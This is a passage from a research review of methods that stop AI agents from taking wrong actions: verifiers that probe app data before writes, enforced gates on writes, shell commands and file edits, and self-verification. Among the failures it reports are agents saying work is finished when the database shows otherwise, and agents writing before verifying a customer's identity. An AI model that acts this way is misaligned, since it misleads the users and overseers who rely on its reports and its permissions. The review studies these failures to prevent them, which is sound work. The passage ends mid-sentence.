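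For many facts, the user is the wrong source. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,022 steps from the simulated shop and a similar airline test. They found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned matters such as records and policies, and 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. For example, an agent can ask a customer what they mean by "a later flight", but it is better off checking the airline's system to find out which flights have seats.

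Li and colleagues built a method for choosing between the two sources. A model proposes K interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, for each interpretation k, a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. Let p̄ be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ H(p_k).

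The part in square brackets is large when different interpretations lead to different actions, and the agent then asks the user. The last term is large when the right action is unclear even under a fixed interpretation, and the agent then looks for evidence in the system. For example, if two interpretations point with certainty to two different flights, all the uncertainty is in the brackets. If both interpretations leave the same two flights equally likely, all the uncertainty is in the last term. With a small model as the agent, the method completed 28.2% of tasks, more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps.

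This method responds to uncertainty, so it could miss a mistake by a user who is clear and confident. If the user with the Python error asked the agent to install the package, every interpretation would probably lead to the same action. Both terms would then be close to zero, and the agent would install the package without checking whether it was already there. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists trust in unverified user reports among the ways agents fail. To catch such errors, an agent has to check some of the user's claims even when the request seems clear.

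## Does inspecting the current data before an action prevent wrong actions?

Inspecting the data just before each write action prevents many wrong actions in simulated tests, but the gain depends on what the agent looks for. On a hard set of tasks in everyday apps, one open-weight model completed 58.4% when it acted immediately and 84.7% when it first listed ways each action could be wrong and looked for evidence of them. The same model completed between 63.5% and 71.9%, depending on the set-up, when it looked for evidence that the action was right, and this approach made some other models worse.

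### Tasks in simulated apps

These results come from AppWorld, a test environment that simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, the payment app Venmo and the bill-sharing app Splitwise. An agent uses the apps by writing Python code that can call 457 functions. The databases behind the apps hold about 370,000 rows on roughly 100 invented users, according to *ProST* (2025). Most experiments report results on a normal set of 168 tasks and a challenge set of 417 tasks that involve apps missing from the training examples.

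Unit tests score each task by examining the result, such as the final contents of the databases. A task has eight tests on average, and the agent must pass all of them to complete it. An agent that orders the right items along with some wrong ones therefore fails. The completion rate is a fairly direct measure of wrong actions, although omitting required actions and answering questions incorrectly also lower it.

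One of Jiang and colleagues' examples shows how a wrong action can look reasonable. A user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order at once, it buys those too. It would find them if it read the cart first.

### Missing information and ignored information

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In 11 of them, the agent had never obtained information that it needed. For example, an agent that was asked to delete a payment card across several apps deleted it in one and assumed that no other app stored it. In another 10 runs, the information was already in the agent's context, but the action contradicted it. The remaining nine had other causes, such as faulty logic or a misread instruction.

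The split differed in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, where 8 of 30 failures involved missing information and 20 involved ignored information. These shares are rough, since the samples are small and a language model sorted the AppWorld failures. But they suggest that reading more data cannot prevent every wrong action. When the agent has already seen the relevant fact, a check has to bring it back to the model's attention.

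### Looking for evidence that an action is right

Jiang and colleagues designed ACCORD to deal with both problems. It works as follows:

1. The agent drafts some code. If the code only reads data, it runs immediately.
2. If the code contains a write action, the software pauses it and sends it to a verifier, along with the task and a record of everything the agent has done and seen. The verifier is another language model, or a second copy of the same one.
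3. The verifier picks out each requirement in the task and looks for evidence in the record that the draft meets it. It probes the apps for anything the record does not settle.
4. The verifier approves or rejects the draft. After a rejection, the software deletes the draft from the agent's context, adds the evidence that the verifier gathered, and has the agent try again.

The verifier is instructed to approve the action if it still can't decide after inspecting the current data. ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt, and these matter a good deal.

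The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed with ACCORD and with ReAct, which here means executing every action immediately.

| Model | Normal, ReAct | Normal, ACCORD | Challenge, ReAct | Challenge, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

Extra time to reconsider does not explain these gains. When GPT-5-mini revised each proposed write without probing anything, it completed 60.1% of normal tasks and 40.1% of challenge tasks, slightly less than with no check. Jiang and colleagues found that these revisions were often based on wrong assumptions about the apps.

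ACCORD made the agent read more. On normal tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.2 reads by its second write with ACCORD, compared with 8.0 with ReAct. On challenge tasks, it had made about 203 reads by its fifteenth write with ACCORD, compared with 123 with ReAct.

### Survey first, or check each action?

Jiang and colleagues also tested parts of ACCORD separately, and the results provide some evidence on when an agent should gather information. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-5-mini completed.

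| Version | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Survey instruction only | 61.9 | not reported |
| Inspection instruction only | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| Both instructions and the verifier (full ACCORD) | 78.0 | 62.6 |

Judging by the prompts in the paper's appendix, the survey instruction tells the agent to list every app's functions before it starts. The inspection instruction applies throughout the task. It tells the agent to read a record's raw content before writing code that depends on its format, and to recheck a function's documentation when a result looks odd.

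The survey did not help on its own. The drop from 63.7% to 61.9% is three tasks out of 168, so it may be chance. Combined with the inspection instruction, the survey seems to have added a few points. Jiang and colleagues argue that an early survey becomes less useful over time because the agent doesn't yet know which action it will take, and the relevant facts are many steps back by the time it acts.

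The experiment tests that argument only narrowly, because the survey covered what the apps can do and not the user's data. An agent that began by reading the user's recent emails and orders might do better or worse.

Adding the verifier, which checks each proposed write, raised completion on normal tasks from 72.0% to 78.0%, or 10 more tasks. On the harder challenge tasks, the agent completed nine more out of 417. Most of the improvement there came from the two instructions telling the agent to read more as it worked, which alone produced 18.4 of ACCORD's 20.6-point gain. The paper reports neither the variation between runs nor results for the verifier without the instructions, so the verifier's own contribution is uncertain.

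### Looking for evidence that an action is wrong

Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong action can pass every check for supporting evidence. Their example is splitting a dinner bill among those who attended. Suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation went to three friends. The agent divides by four and drafts a $30 payment request to each friend. But one friend had cancelled in a message, so only three people ate, and each person's share was $40.

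A verifier that looks for supporting evidence finds $120 on the receipt and three friends on the invitation, which makes four people with the user. The arithmetic is right, so it approves the requests. It could have searched for messages about the dinner, but nothing it found gave it a reason to.

ACCORD's prompt contains a similar example. The user asks to split a $120 bill with three friends, and the agent is about to send $50. The verifier recalculates the share as $30 and rejects the payment. That mistake is easier to catch because the user has said how many people are sharing the bill.

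BlackSwan, the method that Oh and colleagues propose, has the agent's own model try to refute each write before it runs. The model first states what the action should achieve, for instance that everyone who attended will have paid or received a request for an equal share. It then lists up to five specific ways in which this could turn out to be false. The prompt suggests several kinds of mistake:

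- The action affects the wrong items.
- It covers only some of the items.
- It uses a wrong value or function.
- Existing data, such as items already in a cart, will change the result.
- The code ignores something in the user's wording.

In the dinner example, the model might list as possible problems that someone on the guest list did not come or that a friend has already paid. It has to tie each one to a specific part of the code or the task, which helps to exclude vague problems.

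The model starts probing only after this. It must mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, where deferred means that no available evidence can settle it. A search for messages about the dinner finds the cancellation, which confirms the suspicion about the guest list. The software holds back the three requests, and the agent drafts two requests for $40.

The model writes the whole list before it reads anything new. Oh and colleagues say that a model which raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily. The method still depends on the list including the right suspicion. If none of the five suspicions concerns who attended, the agent will send the wrong requests.

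### Two real runs

Oh and colleagues describe two challenge tasks in which ACCORD and BlackSwan started with the same steps and proposed the same action. They picked these tasks to illustrate how the two systems differ, so the examples do not show how often the difference matters.

In one task, the user wanted to disable phone alarms for work meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. Both agents searched the mailbox for "cancel meeting", found two emails, and proposed deleting an alarm. Both checks caught the first mistake, deleting an alarm instead of disabling it.

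The third cancellation was an email titled "Skip this time?" that read "Cannot make it." ACCORD's verifier searched for "cancel", found no other cancelled work meetings and approved the agent's claim that it had finished. Under BlackSwan, the model searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make" in case other coworkers had used different words. It found the email and disabled the third alarm.

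The other task asked whether the user had returned a crescent wrench that month or the month before. Both agents searched the names of returned products for "crescent wrench" and drafted the answer "no". ACCORD's verifier found that the user had returned a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but still approved the answer, because the name did not include the word "crescent". With BlackSwan, the model checked whether this was the same kind of tool by looking it up in the shop's catalogue. The catalogue listed it as a crescent wrench, so the model changed the answer to "yes".

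### How much does BlackSwan help?

The main experiment used Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode, called thinking, switched on or off. The table gives the percentage of challenge tasks completed, averaged over three runs. ACE, one of the methods Oh and colleagues compared, gives the agent notes on strategies and pitfalls from training tasks.

| Method | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (immediate execution) | 58.4 | 48.0 |
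| ACE (notes from earlier tasks) | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD (rerun) | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7 | 81.5 |

BlackSwan was also more consistent. AppWorld groups its tasks into sets of three variants, and with thinking on, BlackSwan completed all three in 72.4% of the challenge sets, compared with 43.2% for ReAct. The gain was smaller on normal tasks, where BlackSwan completed 88.3% of tasks and ReAct completed 72.4%.

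ACE, which gives the agent general advice collected in advance, helped, but that advice couldn't include the fact that a particular coworker had written "Cannot make it." Checking each action against the user's own data before taking it improved the results much more.

BlackSwan's advantage over ACCORD is probably 13 to 15 points, not the 21 points in the table. Jiang and colleagues had not released ACCORD's code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper. They also gave every method only one worked example in its prompt. ACCORD's own paper reports 69.8% on the challenge tasks with the same model, and the rebuilt version reached 71.9% with three worked examples.

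Oh and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from looking for evidence against the action or from writing the list in advance. They ran four versions of BlackSwan on the challenge tasks with thinking off, so the results below can't be compared with the 84.7% in the main experiment.

| The model looks for | List fixed before probing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
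| Evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for evidence against the action, rather than for it, added 5.6 points when the model used a fixed list but made no difference when it didn't. Using the list added 3.4 points when the model looked for evidence for the action and 8.9 when it looked for evidence against it. An agent told only to be sceptical would probably gain little unless it also had to commit to specific doubts and settle each one.

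Even the weakest of the four versions completed 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for ReAct with thinking off. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because it is unclear how many worked examples the four versions included. Still, the gap suggests that much of BlackSwan's advantage comes from features that all four versions presumably share, such as probing before each write and a rule that makes the agent read a function's documentation before calling it.

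### Actions the agent never proposes

Every agent's most common error was leaving out a required change, which a check on proposed writes cannot catch directly. With thinking on, BlackSwan left out 16.1 required changes per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. It also entered 39% fewer wrong values and made 26% fewer unwanted changes.

BlackSwan probably reduces omissions because it treats the agent's claim to have finished as an action to check. The model then lists parts of the task that may be unfinished and looks for evidence of each. BlackSwan rejected the final step in 20.7% of failed runs and 2.9% of successful ones.

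ACCORD also checks the final step, but its verifier rejected that step in only 1.8% of failed runs and 4.1% of successful ones. Some rejections in successful runs may have been useful, since the agent could have fixed a problem and then passed.

BlackSwan also rejected far more of the actions it checked than ACCORD did (54.4% versus 8.4%). Since ReAct completes more than half of the challenge tasks without a check, many of BlackSwan's rejections probably blocked harmless drafts. These false refusals mostly delay the work rather than prevent it, because the agent can redraft. After three redrafts, the latest version runs even if the model still rejects it.

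In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the verifier never read anything from the app where the mistake occurred, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan. Oh and colleagues note that their method doesn't help when an instruction is truly ambiguous. The model may then raise the same doubt about every draft instead of getting the answer it needs from the user.

### Weaker models and higher costs

A check can also lower the completion rate. The table shows the percentage of normal tasks completed by four other models, each tested in a single run.

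| Model | ReAct | ACCORD (rerun) | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 14.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.1 | 29.8 | 52.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.9 | 82.1 | 91.1 |

ACCORD did worse than immediate execution on three of the four models, although two of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. On Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, it completed about a third fewer tasks. Qwen3-4B served as both agent and verifier, so one likely cause is that it was too weak to judge the evidence it collected. But ACCORD did help another small model in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, raising Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in the household game from 33.0% to 40.4%.

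BlackSwan helped every model but used far more computing than ReAct. On Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax M2.7, it used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much on the challenge tasks. The low end counts only the text the model writes, and the high end also includes the text it reads. GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completed 77.5% of the challenge tasks without a check, gained six points but used 8.9 times as much computing.

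ReAct with Qwen3.5-27B cost about 5 cents per challenge task, and BlackSwan cost about 45 cents. Over 100 tasks, the check adds $40 and completes about 26 more tasks, or roughly $1.50 for each additional success. That is cheap if the alternative is a wrong payment, but it may not be for low-stakes work. Turning thinking off cut the model's output by two thirds and lowered completion by only three points. The price fell by less than a fifth, because most of it came from rereading the context.

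BlackSwan also raised the share of correct purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store, from 38.1% to 50.8%. ALFWorld left little room for improvement because ReAct already succeeded in 98.8% of games, compared with 99.3% for ACCORD and 99.5% for BlackSwan. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, ReAct with the same model succeeded in only 80.7% of games, and ACCORD raised this to 88.1%. The gap between the two ReAct scores is larger than the gain from either check, which shows how much a result can depend on the prompt and other details of the set-up.

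### Checking without new data

Other methods inspect less, or are more selective about what they inspect. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduces InferAct, which pauses the agent before certain risky actions, such as clicking "buy now", but reads no new data. A model infers from the steps so far what task the agent seems to be carrying out and compares it with the user's request. If the two don't match, the system alerts the user. In one example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, but the agent's steps led to custom-sized ones.

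In WebShop, an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, initially succeeded on 30.0% of tasks. Its success rate rose to 47.7% after three rounds of alerts and written feedback, and to 57.0% when the simulated user reviewed every task instead. That user was a language model with access to the correct answer, so the improvement reflects good advice as well as good detection.

Many of InferAct's alerts were false alarms. About 71% were justified in WebShop but only about 44% in the household game, based on the scores that Fang and colleagues report for GPT-4 Turbo. InferAct can catch an action that contradicts information the agent has already seen, but not one that is wrong because of something the agent hasn't seen, such as a dinner guest cancelling.

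### Choosing what to probe

An agent with a limited number of steps cannot check everything. EnvProbe, from Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gives each of the agent's beliefs about its surroundings a priority score:

ρ = c + d + s + u.

Here c is the belief's importance to the task, d is how closely it relates to the next action, s reflects the time since the agent last checked it, and u is the model's own uncertainty about it. The agent probes the belief with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold and the agent has probes left.

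Song and Cai tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in simple artificial environments. On tasks that involved a series of tools, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. Leaving out the model's uncertainty raised the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%, so the model was a poor judge of which beliefs were wrong. But leaving it out also reduced the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%.

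Probes that use up steps can produce this kind of trade-off. Suppose an agent has H steps, spends P of them on probes, and needs K effective actions to finish. If each action is effective with probability at most η, then

probability of success ≤ min(1, η(H − P)/K).

If an agent has 30 steps, needs 20 effective actions and η = 0.8, five probes leave the limit at 1. Fifteen probes lower it to 0.6, unless the information they return makes the remaining actions more effective. AppWorld agents can usually take many more steps, so extra checking there mostly adds expense and time.

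EnvProbe's results are weaker evidence than AppWorld's. On tasks about locations and routes, an agent that never probed ended with 38.7% of its beliefs correct, compared with 34.1% for EnvProbe. On the tool tasks, none of EnvProbe's probes corrected a wrong belief, according to the paper's own diagnostic. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations in the scoring.

A program can sometimes inspect the data without a language model. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extracts the assumptions in a coding agent's next command, such as that a file exists or that a module contains a certain name, and checks them against the project's files. In one case, an agent tried to import "env" from a module that contained only "Env". The check takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Of the commands it flagged, 94% were invalid, and its other reported scores imply that it caught about 72% of all invalid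 commands.

In live runs on 79 tasks, the program reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent did not solve more tasks. Most of the commands it blocked would have failed with an error message anyway, and agents often recover from those. Checking beforehand is more useful for silent errors, which, Althoubi notes, later tests and human reviewers can also miss. Programs can also apply a company's rules this way. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, a program reads a flight booking before a cancellation.

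### Data that change after the check

A probe shows the data as they were when the agent read them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when someone else changes the data between the check and the write. The tasks involved computer infrastructure, such as releasing a new dataset or granting access to a system.

When the experimenters forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of trials had unsafe results, the same rate as writing with no check. When the database tested the required conditions as part of the write itself, none of 3,520 trials was unsafe. In ordinary use, changes would rarely fall between the check and the write, so the 45.5% is not an estimate of how often unsafe results would occur there. But the gap grows if an agent spends minutes on other work after its check.

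A simpler safeguard is to cancel the write if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. This also prevented unsafe writes, but in trials where the change was harmless or irrelevant, it blocked 80% of the actions, while testing the specific conditions blocked none.

But the conditions have to be complete. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover, and none were blocked. In the dinner example, a payment app could refuse to send a request to a friend who has already paid, because its database records payments. It could not check for a cancellation that exists only in a text message, so the agent would still have to look for that.

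## Do enforced checks work better than instructions to check?

Enforced checks work better than instructions when software applies them directly to the write action. In a simulated bank, a gate that blocked every write until the agent had verified the customer's identity eliminated unauthorized writes without lowering the share of tasks completed. A program that steered the same model through fixed phases, including one for verification, did not change the violation rate, and the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. Written instructions reduced violations only for models that often skipped the check. However, a gate tests only the conditions its designers specified, and many wrong actions meet all of them.

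### A simulated bank

In τ-bench's simulated shop, the agent receives the policy and all of its tools at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark with a bank that keeps its rules in 698 documents. The bank's 97 tasks, such as opening an account or disputing a transaction, require an average of about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after it finds their names in the documents. A task counts as complete if the final database matches the expected one.

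In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the customer's recent transactions, the bank's policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead.

The best agent that had to search for documents completed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues put exactly the right documents in the prompt, the best result rose to 39.7%, so most failures remained even when the agent had all the rules it needed.

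### One rule, three ways to secure it

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, a paper by researchers at Singapore Management University, uses this bank to compare ways of getting agents to follow one rule. The agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes anything.

The written instructions are three text files, about 4,600 tokens in total, that the researchers added to the agent's prompt. They describe the bank's procedures, the usual order of a conversation and how to search the documents, but the agent can ignore them.

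The phase program divides the conversation into greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Ordinary code decides which phase the agent is in, and the agent gets only the tools and instructions for that phase. If the agent reaches execution without having verified the customer, the code sends it back to verification.

The gate, described earlier, blocks any write before a successful verification but otherwise lets the agent use any tool in any order.

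The table shows results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, an open-weight model, with the right documents already in its prompt.

| Version | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Written instructions | 5.4% | 48.4% | $0.0118 |
| Phase program | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Gate | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

The gate blocks writes until verification, so none of the agent's 467 writes ran early. The agent still completed about as many tasks as before. Its completion rate rose from 46.2% to 49.0%, but the gain is probably chance, because each version attempted each task only once, and repeating some runs changed the results by about three tasks.

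The gate had few writes to block in this test, because the agent without an added check wrote too early in only four of 93 tasks. The researchers did not try the gate on Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks under the same conditions. A gate would stop those writes too, but blocking so many could affect task success differently.

The increase in cost with the gate is also hard to explain. The researchers attribute it to longer conversations, since the agent sometimes has to go back and verify. But if only about 4% of tasks needed that, each of those tasks would have to cost more than 30 times the usual amount to produce the higher average, so something else probably contributed.

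### Why the phase program could be bypassed

The phase program controls which phase the agent is in but does not test each write. It infers the phase from a few recorded facts, such as whether the agent has identified the customer, and checks for a successful verification only in the execution phase. If it misclassifies the conversation, for example as a request for general advice, the agent can write without passing that check.

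With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a smaller model that had to search for its documents, the program increased the number of tasks with unauthorized writes. Six tasks had such a write only with the program, and the program prevented none.

The program also made DeepSeek-v4-Pro worse at its work, probably because each phase allows only some of the tools. The share of its writes with the right details fell from 72.2% to 53.3%. The model repeated the same failing call at least four times in a row in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 1.1% without the program. The phase program significantly lowered task success for four of the five models in the study when they had the right documents.

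These results come from one phase program, and a better one might classify conversations more accurately. Adding a gate to each write would close the loophole, but it would not fix the tasks that failed because of the restrictions.

### When written instructions helped

The researchers tested each of the five models in two setups, one with the right documents in the prompt and one with a search tool. Written instructions significantly reduced violations in three of the ten combinations of model and setup. The table shows the percentage of tasks with an unauthorized write.

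| Model and source of documents | No added check | Written instructions | Phase program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in the prompt | 41.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, search | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, search | 14.6 | 3.1 | 13.5 |

Without an added check, agents in the other seven combinations broke the rule in at most 10.4% of tasks, and instructions made no significant difference. The baseline prompt already contained the bank's general policy, so the experiment measures the effect of more detailed instructions, not of having any.

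The improvement can come with a lower completion rate. With the documents in its prompt, Haiku completed 25.0% of tasks without the extra instructions, 15.6% with them, and 5.3% under the phase program. The program also looks less effective when measured by individual writes, since 27.6% of Haiku's writes still came before verification, compared with 12.5% under the written instructions.

Instructions were more useful when the agent had to find documents itself. Across all five models, when the documents were in the prompt, the version with instructions did better on 36 of the 85 tasks where results differed. When the agent had to search, it did better with instructions on 37 of 59 such tasks. The researchers suggest that the instructions supply procedures that a poor search misses, but mostly add more text to read when the agent already has those procedures.

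Instructions also raised the share of writes with the right details in all ten combinations, by 1 to 11 percentage points. This rarely led to more completed tasks, because a typical task requires eight writes and one wrong write fails it.

A violation rate depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. With the documents in its prompt, Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. Instructions appeared to help a great deal with the first customer but not with the second. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, was worse at moving the conversation through the identity check, so the agent more often wrote without it. Rates from studies with different simulated customers are therefore not comparable.

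A low rate can also mean that the agent makes few writes. Gemma 4, a small open model, made 0.33 writes per task, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 5.34. In one task, Gemma looked up the same customer 27 times and did nothing else.

### Gates on shell commands

A gate can also test whether an action is well formed. Althoubi built one for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to run programs, and tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The gate checks that the syntax is valid, the program exists, and the program's help text lists every option used.

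The gate caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the options check, because the software sometimes failed to extract a real option from the help text. The checks for syntax and missing programs are exact and caught every error of those two kinds, which made up half of the invalid commands in the test.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a nuisance in ordinary work. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, a gate with these rates would flag about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones. Althoubi reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0%, without missing more errors, by ignoring one ambiguous type of option. He also recommends that only the exact checks block a command, while the options check gives a warning. The gate takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command once it has read a program's help text.

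### Gates on file edits

A misplaced file edit often raises no error, so an enforced check matters more for file edits than for most shell commands. Althoubi took 640 edits to Python files and decided in advance what each edited file should contain. Before applying each edit, Althoubi moved or reindented the surrounding code to imitate a file that has changed since the agent read it.

When edits gave their location by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. An agent can cause such a shift itself by adding a line near the top of a file, which makes all later line numbers wrong. Edits that named the function to replace were safer, but 12.7% of them changed the wrong function even in an unmodified file, because two functions had the same name.

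Edits that quoted the exact text to replace were never silently misapplied. If the text had changed, the software could not find it and returned an error. But only 17.6% of these edits succeeded on the altered files. Accepting approximate matches raised this to 97.7%, but 2.3% of the edits then went to the wrong place without an error. When an edit changed several parts of a file at once, the share that went to the wrong place without an error rose to 39.3%.

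The software must also reject an edit when the quoted text appears more than once. A version that used the first match put 2.0% of exact-text edits in the wrong place.

Althoubi's guard for edits combines these rules. It applies an edit if the quoted text has exactly one match. Otherwise it looks for approximate matches and accepts the best one only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the runner-up. The guard made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for approximate matching alone. The agent can recover from a refusal by reading the file again, which usually takes much less work than finding a corrupted file later.

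The errors in both tests were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all valid, so the results show how the gates handle certain errors but not how often agents make them.

### Conditions before and after a call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to many tools at once. Its software keeps a record of trusted facts, such as verified account numbers. Before each call, the software checks that the record contains what the tool requires. After the call, it adds the result to the record only if the result has the right form and fits the tool's description.

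With GPT-5.2, the full system completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across navigation, code repositories and finance. The rate fell to 52.5% without the check before each call, 46.2% without the check after each call, and 37.6% without either. The system rejected 29.4% of calls. The most common reason was an invented value, such as a nonexistent account number, and the second most common was empty results.

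These gains are in task success, and the experiment did not count unauthorized or harmful writes. The check before the call matters more for preventing harm. If a tool has already sent a payment, rejecting its result keeps bad information out of the agent's record but does not reverse the payment.

### Valid actions that are wrong

All of these gates can check that an action is well formed and that the agent has permission to take it, but not that it is the right action. Suppose the agent in the lost-wallet task verifies the customer and then freezes the card, when the bank's policy requires the agent to cancel it. The identity gate still lets the write through, because the customer asked for the freeze, the card exists and the tool works. In the Singapore test, about half of the tasks failed even with the gate in place.

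More gates would prevent some of these failures. Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order, for instance by requesting a higher credit limit while a dispute was pending, which the bank's rules forbid. In about 4%, it trusted a false statement from the customer, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute. A program could test for both by reading the dispute record. But about 14.5% of failures involved comparing several financial products, and about 23% involved poor searches or unfounded assumptions. Rules for those are hard to write, so catching them requires a probe that looks for evidence against the particular action, or a second model's judgment.

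In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how often failed work looks finished. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox, has 507 office tasks in areas such as hotel bookings, car insurance and staff IT support, and each model attempts every task 20 times. Software compares the final database with the expected one, so it detects missing changes, unwanted changes and wrong values.

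Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room away from the elevators. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The guest would discover this only at check-in.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the agent had called at least one write tool and ended the conversation normally. In 67.2% of all the failed runs, the agent had done both and the last tool response contained no error. Someone who looked only at these signs would have counted two thirds of the failures as successes. The database comparison found a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed runs, an unwanted change in 43.3% and a missing change in 25.4%. Many runs had more than one of these errors.

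The 67.2% is based only on the last tool response, so it doesn't measure the share of failures that a gate would miss. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by what happened during the whole run, an average of 79.9% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search from which the agent did not recover. In many of those runs, the software probably rejected a bad call and the agent then failed to find a good one. Another 10.3% involved a write that succeeded but left the wrong result. That figure is probably too low, because any run with an unresolved tool error went into the larger category even if it also contained a wrong write.

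The repeated runs also show why relying on a model to follow a rule every time is risky. GPT-5.4 completed 462 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 128 on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average success rate at 66.5%, completed 241 tasks every time. A gate applies its rule on every attempt, however much the agent's behavior varies.

A company can't use ThinkingBox's database comparison as a gate, because it would need to know the correct final database in advance. But it can enforce a narrower check. In the hotel example, software could reread the booking and block the agent's confirmation while the special requests field is empty. That would catch the missing request, but the confirmation would still go through if the agent had added the request to another guest's booking and the software read that booking.

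## Can a model check its own work without outside information?

A model can catch some of its own mistakes without outside information, but much less reliably than a program or a search can. Self-checks work best when the context contains everything needed to judge the answer, and worst when the answer depends on a fact the model lacks. On legal questions, turning on reasoning at its highest setting cut GPT-5.2's failure rate from 46.4% to 25.7%, but extra reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. When judging whether citations were real, 13 models from 2024 and 2025 did worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 38%.

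### Early tests on planning

In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their answers by criticizing them and trying again. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this idea in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, using Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a plan and then judged, in response to a separate prompt, whether the plan was valid. If it judged the plan invalid, it used the criticism to try again, up to a limit of 15 attempts.

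The loop solved 55 of 100 problems. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single attempt and 88 when a conventional program checked its plans. As a verifier, GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved were wrong. With a single attempt and no check, 60% were wrong. Some of that improvement may come from having more attempts.

GPT-4 was a better verifier than its approval of 38 of the 45 invalid final plans suggests. The loop stopped at the first approval, so an invalid plan that GPT-4 approved always became a final plan, while one that it rejected was usually not counted. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and approved only 92. In a later test on 500 Blocksworld plans, it approved 19% of the invalid ones. But a loop gives even a fairly good verifier many chances to approve an invalid plan. If each invalid plan has a 19% chance of approval and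 the verdicts are independent, the chance of approving at least one of five is about 65%.

### Judging, criticizing and revising

The later test comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, which separates three abilities that a self-check needs. The model has to judge whether an answer is right, say what is wrong with it, and use that criticism to write a better one. GPT-4 again played every role, on 100 problems of each type:

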